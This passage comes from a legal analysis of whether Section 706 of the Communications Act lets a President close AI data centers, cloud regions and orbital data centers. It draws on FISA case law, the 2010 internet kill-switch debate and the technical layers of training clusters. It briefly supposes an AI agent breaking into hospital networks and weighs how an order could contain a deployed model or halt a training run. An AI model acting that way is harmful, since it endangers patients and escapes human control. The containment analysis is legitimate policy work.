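He also read the catch-all phrase narrowly. When a general phrase follows a list, courts usually limit it to things of the same kind, so any "other" provider had to offer a communication service resembling those already listed. Congress had used much broader language in other surveillance laws to describe who must assist, and he took this as a sign that it intended a narrower reach here.

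The government told Contreras that it needed the company's help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". He wrote that he took this seriously, but that it could not change the statute's meaning. If the government wanted broader authority for national security, he wrote, "its recourse is with Congress." He left the directive in force for the other service.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review affirmed the decision in 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the panel was Judges David Sentelle, Stephen Higginson and Robert Miller. The emptywheel blog post *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) quotes their view that the service, "and nothing else about the provider", is the crux of each definition.

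### Congress widens the definition, then lets it lapse

The government took Contreras's advice, and in April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and added a new kind of provider. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the addition covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. A provider no longer had to be in the communication business or have access to the communications themselves. Congress exempted dwellings, community facilities, restaurants and places such as hotels.

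The Senate Intelligence Committee said it meant something far narrower. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the committee described the change as technical and intended "exclusively" for the type of company in the court case. It said that the number of companies the government had in mind was "extremely small", and that the Justice Department would report to Congress every six months on how it used the definition. The definition itself contains none of these limits, and the committee's chairman put the statement in the record on May 2, after the bill had become law. The assurances in House Report 1546 have the same weakness.

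The amended definition expired automatically on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Existing directives continue until their own end dates, and the surveillance court can still enforce them. The current court orders end on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress sat, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without a warrant requirement. One bill would renew the section unchanged, and another would narrow the definition of a provider, so the 2024 wording may or may not return.

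### How far the surveillance case carries over

Contreras's refusal to let national security broaden a definition would help an AI company most. He was a judge on a specialized court that regularly hears secret evidence, and he accepted that the government had a serious need, but he still treated the scope of the law as a question of what its words mean. *Dakota Central* similarly separated the need for an order from the scope of the law, and a company fighting an order under Section 706 would ask a court to do the same.

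His reasoning also supports the transmission reading of "facility". Equipment does not become part of a communication service just because it makes communication possible or holds communications. This point applies fairly strongly to AI chips, because almost everything they process arrived by wire at some stage.

But FISA was written to enlist companies, so it defined providers by the services they sell. Section 706's wire power applies to property, and subsection (d) names a "facility or station" without mentioning what its owner sells. In the surveillance case, the company could be a provider for one service and fall outside the law for another. A building is harder to divide that way, and the government would argue that one qualifying use is enough to let the President close it. A data center company would answer that subsection (d) also lets him remove "apparatus and equipment", so an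 order can single out the machines that communicate and leave the rest alone.

FISA's borrowed definition of "wire communication" covers only transfers of the human voice, and data traffic counts as "electronic communication". The 1934 Act's definition includes signals of all kinds, so the government starts from a broader term in a Section 706 case than it had in the FISA case before Judge Contreras.

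The ruling is also easy to overstate. The government did not argue that the company offered a remote computing service, so Contreras never decided whether it did. Many cloud companies probably do, since they sell storage and processing to the public, and that part of FISA would have covered them all along. Outsiders also can't tell whether the disputed service resembled renting out AI chips. If the company only supplied space, power and cooling for other people's servers, the ruling would be most useful to companies that do the same.

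The remote computing category may help AI companies more than the ruling itself does. Congress created the category in 1986, in a privacy law from which FISA borrowed the term, and listed it separately from communication services. Congress named computer processing when it wanted a law to cover it, and it has never named it in Section 706.

The 2024 amendment to FISA allows a similar argument. Congress had to change FISA's text to cover companies with access to communication equipment, and because the new wording was so broad, it exempted homes and restaurants. Section 706(d) has no such exemptions, which makes it less likely that Congress meant it to be read as broadly. The government could respond that the definition of wire communication has included "apparatus" since 1934, so Section 706 never had the gap that Congress filled in FISA. But the apparatus must be incidental to transmission,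 whereas the 2024 wording required only that the equipment "may be used" to transmit or store communications.

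## The earlier dispute over whether Section 706 covers the internet

Between 2009 and 2013, senators, officials and lawyers argued over whether Section 706 already let the President shut down the internet. Their debate is the closest thing to a literature on the wire power. Most of them thought the section probably reached the networks of internet carriers. They were much less sure about the computers attached to those networks, a category that includes AI clusters. The debate also covers the wire power less than it appears to, because some of its best-known contributors relied on the radio power instead.

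### How the "kill switch" debate began

On April 1, 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced a bill that would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and then order "the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to and from compromised government networks and critical infrastructure. Opderbeck, in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012), points out that the bill set no time limit on these orders and gave neither Congress nor the courts a way to review them. Opponents called it an internet "kill switch", and a Senate committee softened it in March 2010.

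Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a second bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, on June 10, 2010. It drew the same criticism. According to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010), the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that the government could use the bill to limit or shut down traffic on private systems.

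Five days later, Philip Reitinger of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate that Section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities". He suggested adjusting the Communications Act instead of passing "overlapping legislation". Later writers often cite this testimony as proof that the executive branch claims a kill switch, although the sentence they usually quote does not mention the internet or identify a subsection. The idea that the Act gives the president authority in cyberspace was also new. *Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021) found that a 2009 White House review was the first document to list the Act as a source of that authority.

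The bill's sponsors used the testimony to support their bill. In *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Lieberman and Collins quoted the wire power, called it "nearly unchecked authority", and argued that their bill would make a President far less likely to use it. Lieberman was more careful in remarks the committee also published, saying that the President could "arguably" take over or shut down much of the country's communications. He called that power a sledgehammer and his bill a scalpel. The committee added some limits and approved the bill unanimously on June 24, according to EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010).

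### The Senate committee's view

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee explained its position that December in its report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010). It described an exercise earlier that year that simulated a massive cyberattack. In the exercise, Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who played the attorney general, warned repeatedly that no settled law governed what the President could order private companies to do.

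The committee understood Section 706 to let the President take over wire communications and, "if the President so chooses, shut a network down". But it thought it unclear whether he could order a lesser step, such as blocking a particular malicious signature (a pattern that identifies harmful code or traffic). It also doubted that he could direct a company "outside of the communications sector", such as a power plant, to protect its own networks.

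The bill would have filled this gap by letting the President order emergency measures during an actual or imminent attack on the most critical infrastructure. It required him to use the least disruptive measures that would work, and it limited them to 30 days unless he extended them. Congress had to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The bill did not let the government take over a company's systems.

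The committee gave no reasons for its reading of Section 706 and did not discuss what counts as a facility for wire communication. It also misnamed the statute the "Telecommunications Act of 1934". The committee had an interest in the answer, since a broad existing power made the bill look like a restraint and gaps in that power made it look necessary. Its conclusions are still sensible, because an internet carrier's network plainly carries communications by wire and a power plant exists to make electricity.

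### What the committee's doubts mean for an AI developer

The doubt about whether Section 706 covers other sectors would help an AI developer. Like a power company, it usually buys outside connections from carriers and uses internal networks to run its own machinery. The committee evidently did not find it obvious that a power plant is a facility for wire communication, although the plant would be one on a literal reading of the Act because its control system sends signals over wires. The government's list of critical infrastructure sectors also separates information technology from communications, so most AI companies could say that they too are outside the communications sector.

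Government lawyers could reply that the committee doubted only whether the President could tell a power company how to protect its systems, and did not rule out his closing one of the company's facilities. That reply is fair, but like House Report 1546, it supports presidential authority only over the company's communication lines.

The doubt about lesser steps would matter if the President wanted to stop one training run in a data center that also served hospitals and banks. Subsection (d) does not mention ordering an owner to stop one job or cut off one customer, so if the committee was right, the President might have to close the whole data center to stop the run.

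The committee was probably too cautious on this point. A department that controls a facility can presumably decide what the facility does. In 1942 the Defense Communications Board relied partly on the wire power for a step as limited as putting urgent telephone calls ahead of others. So if the wire power covers an AI cluster, the President could probably have a department take control of the cluster and stop a single run.

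### The case that the power already exists

Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, defended the Lieberman bill in June 2010. In *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934*, he argued that the bill contained no kill switch and that the only one was already in Section 706. But the passage he quoted comes from the section's radio power and only lets the President suspend FCC rules for devices that emit radiation, which would not disconnect a network.

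Rosenzweig (2012), a former Homeland Security official, quoted the wire power in *The Internet "Kill Switch" Debate* but treated the radio power as more relevant. He reported the argument that computers are covered because they emit electromagnetic radiation. He thought both sides had plausible arguments and expected any use of the Act in a cyber emergency to end up in court. The radiation argument does not help a President close computers, because they are neither radio stations nor long-range navigational aids.

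Thompson's student note, *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), dealt with the wire power more directly. He wrote it after Egypt's government cut off the country's internet on January 28, 2011, during mass protests. He relied on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when he acts against its will. Thompson reasoned that Section 706 is an express authorization, so "the only impediment to a government takeover" is the proclamation of a state or threat of war. He thought a President could well issue one, since the Pentagon had just declared that a cyberattack can be an act of war.

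Thompson's argument works well for a telephone company or an internet carrier. But Jackson's framework applies only after a court has decided what Congress authorized. An AI company would say that Congress authorized closing only communication facilities and that its cluster is not a communication facility, which Thompson's argument does not rebut.

Opderbeck had a more developed theory in his 2013 article on a "hidden" kill switch. The FCC was then claiming broad authority over the internet to enforce net neutrality, and he warned that supporters of those rules might have "handed the President emergency powers over the Internet" without noticing. The connection is plausible because the FCC's general authority and the wire power in Section 706 both depend on what counts as communication by wire. Opderbeck left open how far the section reaches and urged Congress to define and limit the President's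 powers expressly.

On this theory, Section 706 seems less likely to reach AI developers than internet carriers, at least until the FCC claims authority over AI. However, the FCC's claims are only indirect evidence of what the President's power over wire communications covers, because Congress granted that power and the FCC cannot expand or narrow it by deciding what to regulate.

### West's case against a kill switch

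West's article is the fullest argument that Section 706 does not let the President shut down the internet. West, an Army lawyer at US Cyber Command writing in a personal capacity, thought most scholars had accepted the opposite view too quickly. She concluded that existing law is inadequate if the government needs to isolate or shut down computers or networks during a massive cyberattack, and proposed that Congress create a quarantine power.

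Most of her argument concerns the radio power. She set the wire power aside largely because it requires a state or threat of war, which few cyberattacks would create. In a footnote, she added that the internet is better described as "electronic" communication and so falls outside the Act. This is her weakest point, because Congress drew the distinction between wire and electronic communication in a 1986 privacy law, and the 1934 definition does not contain it.

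Some of her evidence about the radio power is more useful. In 1934, Congress deliberately left the word "systems" out of that power, after testimony that it would let the President shut down entire telephone and radio systems. The wire power also covers only a "facility or station". An AI company could argue that a cluster spread over several buildings is a system, which Congress chose not to include. That argument wouldn't help the company much, because the President could still try to close the buildings one by one.

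West also describes the 1951 hearings on extending the radio power to devices that might guide enemy aircraft or missiles. An industry witness warned that the proposed wording could cover electric razors, lamps and oil heaters. The Air Force general presenting the bill accepted that most electronic devices might "technically" fall within it but assured senators that covering them was not its purpose. Congress added the five-mile limit rather than rely on his assurance.

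The hearings strengthen the case against the literal reading, because Congress saw that ordinary machines shared a physical property with communications equipment and changed the text to exclude those machines. Chips that exchange signals over cables similarly share a property with telephone lines. The government would answer that Congress added the limit only to the radio power, not the wire power.

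West's argument from deregulation is less convincing, because the President can close a wire facility whether or not any FCC rule applies to it. She reasoned that the FCC's 2018 order had removed the rules on internet service, leaving him nothing to suspend. She also expected courts to defer to the FCC's view of the internet, which they no longer have to do.

Like Thompson, West applied Jackson's framework, but she put an internet shutdown at or near the lowest level of presidential power because she thought Congress had chosen to leave the internet largely unregulated. They almost entirely agree on the framework but disagree about what the statute covers. The parties to a case about an AI cluster would probably do the same.

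### Where AI clusters fit in the debate

The government can easily argue that Section 706 covers internet carriers, because their lines and switches exist to move messages. A court that excluded them would have to explain why a telegram counts as wire communication and an email does not. West's main objection is partly about personal devices rather than carriers' equipment. She argued that the internet consists of personal devices connected through a network, and that Congress had excluded such devices.

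The dispute in 2010 was about whether Section 706 covers the computers at the ends of the lines, such as a power plant's control system or a home computer. An AI cluster is more like these than like a carrier's switch. It is far larger than a home computer and sends far more data, but neither its size nor its traffic shows that its purpose is communication.

The two situations also differ in what the government would be trying to stop. Participants in the kill switch debate were mainly worried about attacks that travel over networks. West's example is DNSChanger, a computer virus. The government took over the malicious servers behind it and worked with internet providers to cut off infected computers. This took many months and depended on court orders and voluntary cooperation.

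An infected computer threatens others through what it sends, so disconnecting it removes most of the danger. The same is true of an AI agent that is breaking into hospital networks from a data center, provided that no copy is running elsewhere. But cutting a data center's outside lines might not stop a training run if the data and chips it needs are already on site. If Section 706 gave the President power over only the carriers, the President would therefore have a better chance of containing a deployed model than of preventing a company from training a new one.

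### Bills to narrow or repeal the section

Egypt's internet shutdown made the American bills harder to defend. Lieberman, Collins and Carper condemned it on February 1 while planning to reintroduce their own bill (Rashid, eWeek, 2011). According to Rosenzweig, the new version expressly denied the President any power to cut Americans off from the internet generally. A 2012 successor dropped the emergency powers. Opderbeck called their removal "something of a ruse" because Section 706 would have remained in force. None of these bills became law.

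Later proposals dealt with Section 706 itself. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, drew attention to the wire power in a speech about internet shutdowns abroad, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman, proposed a bill to strictly limit the whole section. Under her bill, the President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means, according to her office's summary, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*.

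Under Eshoo's bill, the President would have to notify congressional leaders and senior officials within 12 hours. His order would normally lapse after 48 hours unless three-fifths of both chambers approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. Both customers and providers could claim compensation, so a business that lost access to a cloud service might be paid for its losses if Section 706 covered that service. But the summary does not mention any change to the phrase "facility or station for wire communication". Even if Congress had passed the bill, a court would have to decide whether an AI cluster qualifies.

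Senator Rand Paul and Representative Tulsi Gabbard proposed a blunter bill in 2020, the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, to stop a President from using the section to cut off the internet. Congress passed neither that bill nor Eshoo's. Unpassed bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and Eshoo left the House in January 2025, so another member would have to reintroduce hers. Writing in JURIST in December 2025, Joyce was still urging Congress to revisit the section and add checks.

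These failed bills are poor evidence of what Section 706 means. Congress may reject a proposal because members dislike it, because they think existing law already covers the problem, or because they run out of time. The Supreme Court made much the same point in a 1990 pension case, *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* For example, civil liberties groups feared the emergency powers in the cybersecurity bills of 2010 to 2012, business groups objected to the new security standards, and the sponsors said the President already had broader powers than they were proposing. The bills to narrow Section 706 are equally ambiguous, since their sponsors may have believed that it covers the internet or only feared that a President would say so.

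An AI company could point out that the Court in *Youngstown* gave weight to Congress's refusal in 1947 to let the government seize plants to settle strikes. But Congress made a fairly clear choice then, when it passed a major labor law that set up a different procedure. The 2010 bill is weaker evidence of Congress's view because the full Senate never voted on it. Similarly, the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act does not show that the President lacks power over AI data centers under existing law.

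## Applying the definition to AI clusters and cloud services

Under the reading that best fits the Communications Act, the wire power covers the fiber connecting an AI cluster to other places, but not the chips that do the computing. The switches that pass data between racks inside the building are harder to classify. An order closing the outside lines would cut off a model's remote users almost at once, but a training run inside a single building might continue.

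Whether each part of a cluster is a "facility or station for wire communication" depends on which of three readings a court adopts. The carrier reading covers networks that serve the public, the transmission reading covers equipment for moving messages between places, and the literal reading covers anything that sends signals over a cable.

### The layers of a cluster

Microsoft has described two AI data centers, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, that share a design called Fairwater. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the basic unit is a rack that holds up to 72 Nvidia chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks.

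During training, each chip processes its own slice of the training data. The chips then share their results with each other and update the model together, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. They repeat this cycle many times, and one slow link can leave the other chips idle. A training run therefore depends on constant transmission between chips, even if nobody outside the building sends or receives anything.

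Inside a rack, very fast links let the chips use one another's memory over a few meters at most. Between racks, switches send partial results from chip to chip at up to 800 gigabits a second over Ethernet, the same family of technology that connects office computers. Microsoft gave the Atlanta center two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks. Fiber carries the same kind of data a few hundred meters between buildings on a campus, and over long distances between sites in different states.

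The last layer connects the cluster to customers and the company's own staff. It carries questions in and answers out, and can also deliver training data and engineers' commands. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that data centers rely mainly on fiber for this traffic and that the largest ones are concentrated where fiber is readily available.

The three readings cover different layers:

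| Layer | Carrier reading | Transmission reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Links within a rack | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Covered |
| Network joining racks | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| Private fiber between buildings | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Private fiber between distant sites | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
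| Connections to customers | Covered where they belong to a public network | Covered | Covered |

The links within a rack are fairly easy to exclude on the transmission reading. A chip that reads data from another chip's memory is doing what any processor does when it fetches a number, only from slightly farther away. Government lawyers could cite Microsoft's own description of these links as providing "communication within the rack", but Microsoft also calls the whole cluster a single supercomputer, and engineers use "communication" for almost any exchange of signals, including those inside a laptop.

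Whether the switches between racks qualify is a closer question. A switch receives data addressed to a particular chip and forwards it unchanged, much as a telephone exchange connects a call, and the Act's definition lists "forwarding" as an example. A hotel switchboard is probably a facility for wire communication even when it connects two guests' rooms and the call stays inside the building.

An AI company's usual argument, that transmission in a data center is incidental to computing, helps less here. The definition covers apparatus incidental to a transmission, which plainly includes a network switch. The company would have to argue that the traffic between racks is not communication at all, because the racks are parts of one machine and no person at one rack is sending a message to a person at another. The Act does not require a person at each end, so this argument relies on the ordinary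 meaning of "communication".

A court would probably accept the argument that the switches in an AI cluster are not covered, since otherwise the control wiring in any modern factory would be covered too. But if the switches are covered, the President could stop a training run by closing them, even if the statute does not reach the chips.

The power and cooling equipment is easier to exclude because nearly all of it at Fairwater serves the chips. Microsoft chose not to install on-site backup generation for the Atlanta chips because the local grid is very reliable.

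### A training run inside one building

Suppose a company is training a model on 100,000 chips in one building, where it has already stored the training data. Under the carrier reading, the President could close only the public network's line to the building. Under the transmission reading, he could also close the company's own outside fiber and the equipment that operates it. Under the literal reading, he could close the whole cluster.

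Closing the outside lines might not stop the training run, because the chips would still have electricity, data and connections to one another. Engineers who normally supervise the run remotely would have to travel to the site. Once training ended, they could carry the model out on storage drives, since even a very large model fits on a few of them.

Some kinds of training depend more on outside connections. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the tasks may involve websites or software on other companies' servers. Developers also train models on text that other models write, perhaps at another site. Microsoft lists both reinforcement learning and this "synthetic data generation" among the stages of modern training. A run that relies on other sites for either would stall when the lines closed, unless the company had already moved what it needed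 into the building.

The government would therefore want to reach the switches. But the switches may not count as communication facilities, and the Act's interstate limit might also exclude them, since the results that chips exchange inside a building never leave it. It would be difficult to tie the switches to the traffic on the outside lines in a typical cluster, because the chips exchange results over a separate network from the one that handles outside traffic.

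The choice of reading matters most in this case. The literal reading would let the President stop the run directly, while under the transmission reading his order might only inconvenience the company.

### A training run split between two states

Microsoft opened the Atlanta center in October 2025 and linked it to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles and five states away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. The company designed the two sites to work on the same training job. The network that connects them for this purpose, the AI WAN (wide area network), uses both new fiber and fiber that Microsoft acquired years earlier. Microsoft reports adding 120,000 miles of fiber across the country in a year, increasing its total by more than a quarter.

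This is the easiest of the private links to classify on the transmission reading. Its owner needs the fiber only to carry data from one place to another. It closely resembles the private lines of non-carrier companies that the House committee mentioned in 1941. It also satisfies the interstate limit, if there is one.

The carrier reading would probably exclude Microsoft's network. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, Microsoft built the network specifically for AI and does not share it with general cloud traffic, so the public cannot use it. The result might differ if a developer leased capacity from a telephone company, because the line would then be part of a carrier's business.

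The Section 706 power would cover the fiber between Wisconsin and Georgia, the amplifiers along the route and the equipment that puts data onto the line. It would not cover the chips, since they produce the data rather than transmit it. Microsoft could argue that the fiber is a long cable inside one computer, and a manager at the company has described the linked sites as "a virtual supercomputer". The argument has some technical basis, but a bank could say the same of the network that joins its branches to its central computers, and few judges would accept that a line between two states does not transmit anything.

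Closing the fiber would immediately interrupt a joint training run, because the chips at each site need results from the other. It would not necessarily end the project. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so engineers could restart from the latest copy using only the chips at one site. Each Fairwater site is large enough to be a major cluster by itself.

Microsoft's marketing suggests that an order against the fiber alone could delay a large training run considerably. The company says the linked sites finish in weeks jobs that would otherwise take several months, though this comparison does not measure what would happen if the link failed. If a model was too big to train at one site in any reasonable time, the order might effectively stop the training.

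The wire power could therefore become more useful against training as clusters spread out. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training the newest models now takes several data centers, and the company says it places them far apart because land and electricity are scarce. A developer that can fit an entire training run on one campus is less exposed to an order against long-distance lines.

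The transmission reading probably covers fiber that joins two buildings on a campus, because the fiber moves data between places, as a private telephone line between two factory buildings did in 1942. A company might therefore be able to keep a training run outside Section 706 by putting the same chips under one roof. A court that found this result odd and disliked it could treat the whole campus as one place, which would put the fiber outside the statute, or treat the switches inside each building like the fiber, which would bring them under it.

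### Inference for customers online

When a customer asks a chatbot a question over the internet, the question reaches a data center by wire, the chips compute an answer, and the answer goes back by wire. All three readings cover at least some of the lines involved. The transmission reading also covers the company's own connection equipment. It probably covers the servers that pass each request to a free machine too, because they only forward requests.

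The government has a better argument that the Act covers chips when they answer users' queries than when they train a model. The Act's definition includes "services" incidental to a transmission, and the chips produce an answer only so that the company can send it, while a model produced in training may never leave the building.

The argument still has a problem, because many people produce something only in order to send it. Journalists write articles for news websites, and clerks in 1942 drafted telegrams, but neither the newsroom nor the clerk's desk was part of the telegraph office. The chips are more like a person who writes a message than the equipment that carries it. The reasoning in *American Library Association* about televisions that had finished receiving a program supports this comparison.

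Some inference does help carry messages. Ramzanali describes AI systems in emergency call centers that identify a caller's language and transfer the call to the right person within seconds. A server running such a system helps connect the call, so the transmission reading would cover it. But a President worried about a dangerous model would have little reason to close an emergency call center.

To shut off an ordinary chatbot, the government may not need authority over the chips. Closing a data center's communication lines would end remote use of the model there, although staff on site could still run it. The larger problem is that the company could send customers' requests to another data center, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. To take a popular model offline, the President would have to close the connections at every site that runs it, and an order could not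 reach copies on foreign servers.

The same order could therefore have opposite effects on the two main uses of one cluster. If a company was training a new model in one half of a building and serving customers from the other, closing the outside lines would shut down the service but might leave the training running, and could even free more chips for it.

### A cloud region that also carries email and calls

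Cloud companies sell computing in regions, which are groups of data centers that customers can treat as one location. Microsoft says a traditional data center runs "millions of separate applications", commonly including websites, email and business software. Some of this work is communication on any reading, such as routing internet calls or passing on email. The same buildings may contain racks of AI chips.

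How much the President could close depends on how a court treats a place with several uses. If the court divided the region by function, he could close the servers that handle email and calls, along with the outside links, but not the AI racks. If the court instead considered the region's main use, it would probably find that to be computing and storage, and the whole region would fall outside the statute.

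Section 706 would let the President reach AI clusters only if a single communication service made the whole site a "facility for wire communication". This argument is stronger for a cloud region than for a building that only trains models, because the region contains equipment that carries the public's messages. But the same reading would also cover a hotel with a switchboard, and the surveillance courts avoided a similar result by examining a company's services separately.

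Dividing a region is difficult in practice because cloud software assigns work to whichever machines are free. A server might route calls in the morning and calculate a payroll at night, so an order that listed particular machines could be out of date within hours. The AI part is easier to separate because the chips usually sit in their own racks with their own cooling and network. A company could use this separation to show that the government didn't need to close the AI racks along with the email servers.

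The transmission reading clearly covers the fiber links in a general cloud region, so the President could lawfully close them in a war. But a chatbot's traffic may share that fiber with hospital records, bank transfers and private calls, and a closure would cut off everyone who depended on it. The government's claim is therefore strong against the connections of a busy cloud region, where a closure would do the most damage to other people, and weak against the chips in a cluster used only for AI.

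The carrier reading also has its widest effect here. If a telephone company ran its call-switching software on rented servers in the region, those servers would be part of a network that serves the public. Subsection (d) applies regardless of who owns the facilities, so the cloud company's ownership of the servers would not change this. The carrier reading would still not cover the AI chips in the next room.

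### The radio power and computers on the ground

A President who could not plausibly proclaim a threat of war might turn to the radio power, which is available in any proclaimed national emergency. Under the U.S. Code, he can use it to close radio stations, but the only other devices he can close are those that emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz (in modern units) and could aid navigation "beyond five miles".

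AI chips meet the first half of this test but fail the second. They switch on and off billions of times a second, and this switching leaks weak radio signals well within the frequency range. Metal racks and thick walls block most of the leakage, and a pilot five miles away could not steer by what remained. A data center also gives off heat, which a suitable camera might detect from a long way off, and its lights are visible at night. But visible light and almost all of that heat radiation have frequencies far above 100 gigahertz, so they do not count.

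The power to suspend or amend FCC rules is wider, because that part of subsection (c) has no navigation test and applies to every device that emits radiation. The FCC limits the radio noise that computers may emit. Subsection (g) probably prevents a President from using this power to tighten those limits until no AI chip complied, because he cannot make an amendment that the FCC itself could not make. The FCC sets the limits to prevent interference with radio reception, and a limit meant to stop computing would not serve that purpose.

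The government could also base an argument on mobile phone use. Many people use chatbots on their phones, so a question often travels by radio to a cell tower before it continues by wire to the data center. If every machine that handled the question was "incidental" to its transmission, the data center would be part of a facility for radio communication. The President could then close it in any national emergency.

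That consequence is a good reason to reject such a broad meaning of "incidental". Almost every large computer system in the country now exchanges data with phones. If a customer's phone could make a wire facility count as a radio station, the wire power's narrower trigger would have no effect.

The radio power is of little use against AI data centers on the ground, because most of them could keep operating over fiber if they lost a satellite dish or microwave link.

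### Data centers in orbit

Unlike data centers on the ground, satellites cannot use fiber. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would work as data centers. The project is now called Starmind. On February 4, the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) invited comments. Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the agency to refuse.

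The FCC approved the application on November 25. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full number by November 2040. The agency put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some old satellites in ways other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

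Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, counts nine companies on a list of orbital data center projects kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group. Five are American and need the FCC's approval for their radio frequencies, but only SpaceX has received it. In July, the FCC (2026) adopted new satellite licensing rules with fixed criteria for when an application serves the public interest, and these may speed up later decisions.

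It is far from certain that anyone will build these systems at scale. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says in its filings that its long-term goal would take thousands of launches a year, but Canales calculates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it would use. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the objectors, but the gap between those figures is large enough to support his doubts.

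The wire power would barely apply to the satellites if they are launched. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the system would rely "almost entirely" on laser links between satellites. The lasers would pass traffic to SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites, which would send it by radio to ground stations. The definition of wire communication, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), requires a "wire, cable, or other like connection". A laser link connects two points, but it is not much like a cable. Only the literal reading would cover the satellites, because of the wiring inside each one. The transmission reading would cover the fiber that connects the ground stations to the internet.

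The radio power fits much better. The system would involve three sets of radio stations, and the President could close any of them in a proclaimed national emergency:

- **Backup radios on the data center satellites.** The FCC allows SpaceX to use them only for backup and emergency tracking and commands. It granted half of the downlink range that SpaceX had requested.
- **Starlink satellites.** These would relay the system's everyday traffic to the ground.
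- **Ground stations.** These would receive the traffic and pass it to the internet.

Closing the backup radios would not affect the computing, because the satellites would not normally use them. Closing the ground stations would cut off customers, as closing the fiber does for a data center on land, but it could also interrupt broadband for Starlink's subscribers. Either way, the satellites would still have sunlight, chips and laser links to one another, so a training run already loaded onto them might continue. If the order closed every link to the ground, SpaceX might be unable to tell the satellites to stop or steer them away from a collision. The government would probably do better to take control of the radios and use them to send the shutdown command.

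The government might also claim authority over the whole satellite. The FCC's rules call a satellite a "space station", and SpaceX needed a license to launch and operate each one, including the computers on board. On that view, closing the "station for radio communication" means switching off everything in the satellite. A satellite that sends radio signals from a known orbit might also be suitable as a navigational aid at a distance of more than five miles, unlike any data center on the ground.

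The word "for" again helps the company, because a satellite that carries its routine traffic by laser and keeps a radio for emergencies is a computer with a radio attached. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr called the satellites "orbital compute modules" when he announced the approval. The FCC also viewed its own role narrowly. According to Smith, it ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and Canales reports that it declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) had noted in March that such projects raise questions about the agency's authority over activities that involve more than radio.

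SpaceX could also argue that Section 706 does not apply in space. It told the FCC that the main federal law on environmental review does not apply to "operations solely in space" because they take place outside the United States, and courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. Subsection (c) gives this argument some support. Congress expressly extended the closing power to the Canal Zone, which suggests that it named places outside the ordinary territory of the United States when it wanted to include them.

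The argument would give SpaceX limited protection, because many of the ground stations and the people who send the commands would be on American soil. A President could direct an order at them without settling where the satellites are legally located. SpaceX would also be in the awkward position of arguing that an FCC radio license brings its satellites under American rules for some purposes but not under the Act's emergency powers.

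Orbital data centers are therefore the only AI systems for which the radio power could matter much. A President could use it against their communications without proclaiming a war or a threat of one, and would have at least an arguable claim to the computers as well. A company that moved its chips into orbit to escape shortages of land and electricity on the ground would lose the protection of the wire power's stricter trigger.

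### The five cases compared

The entries analyze what the wire power would cover in each case. They follow from the statute's text, and no court has ruled on any of them. For orbital data centers, the radio power could separately reach the radio stations and perhaps the satellites.

| Case | Carrier reading | Transmission reading | Literal reading | Likely effect of closing what the transmission reading covers |
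|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one building | Public network's line to the site | Outside connections; internal switches doubtful | Whole cluster | Training may continue if the data are on site; it stops if the switches are covered |
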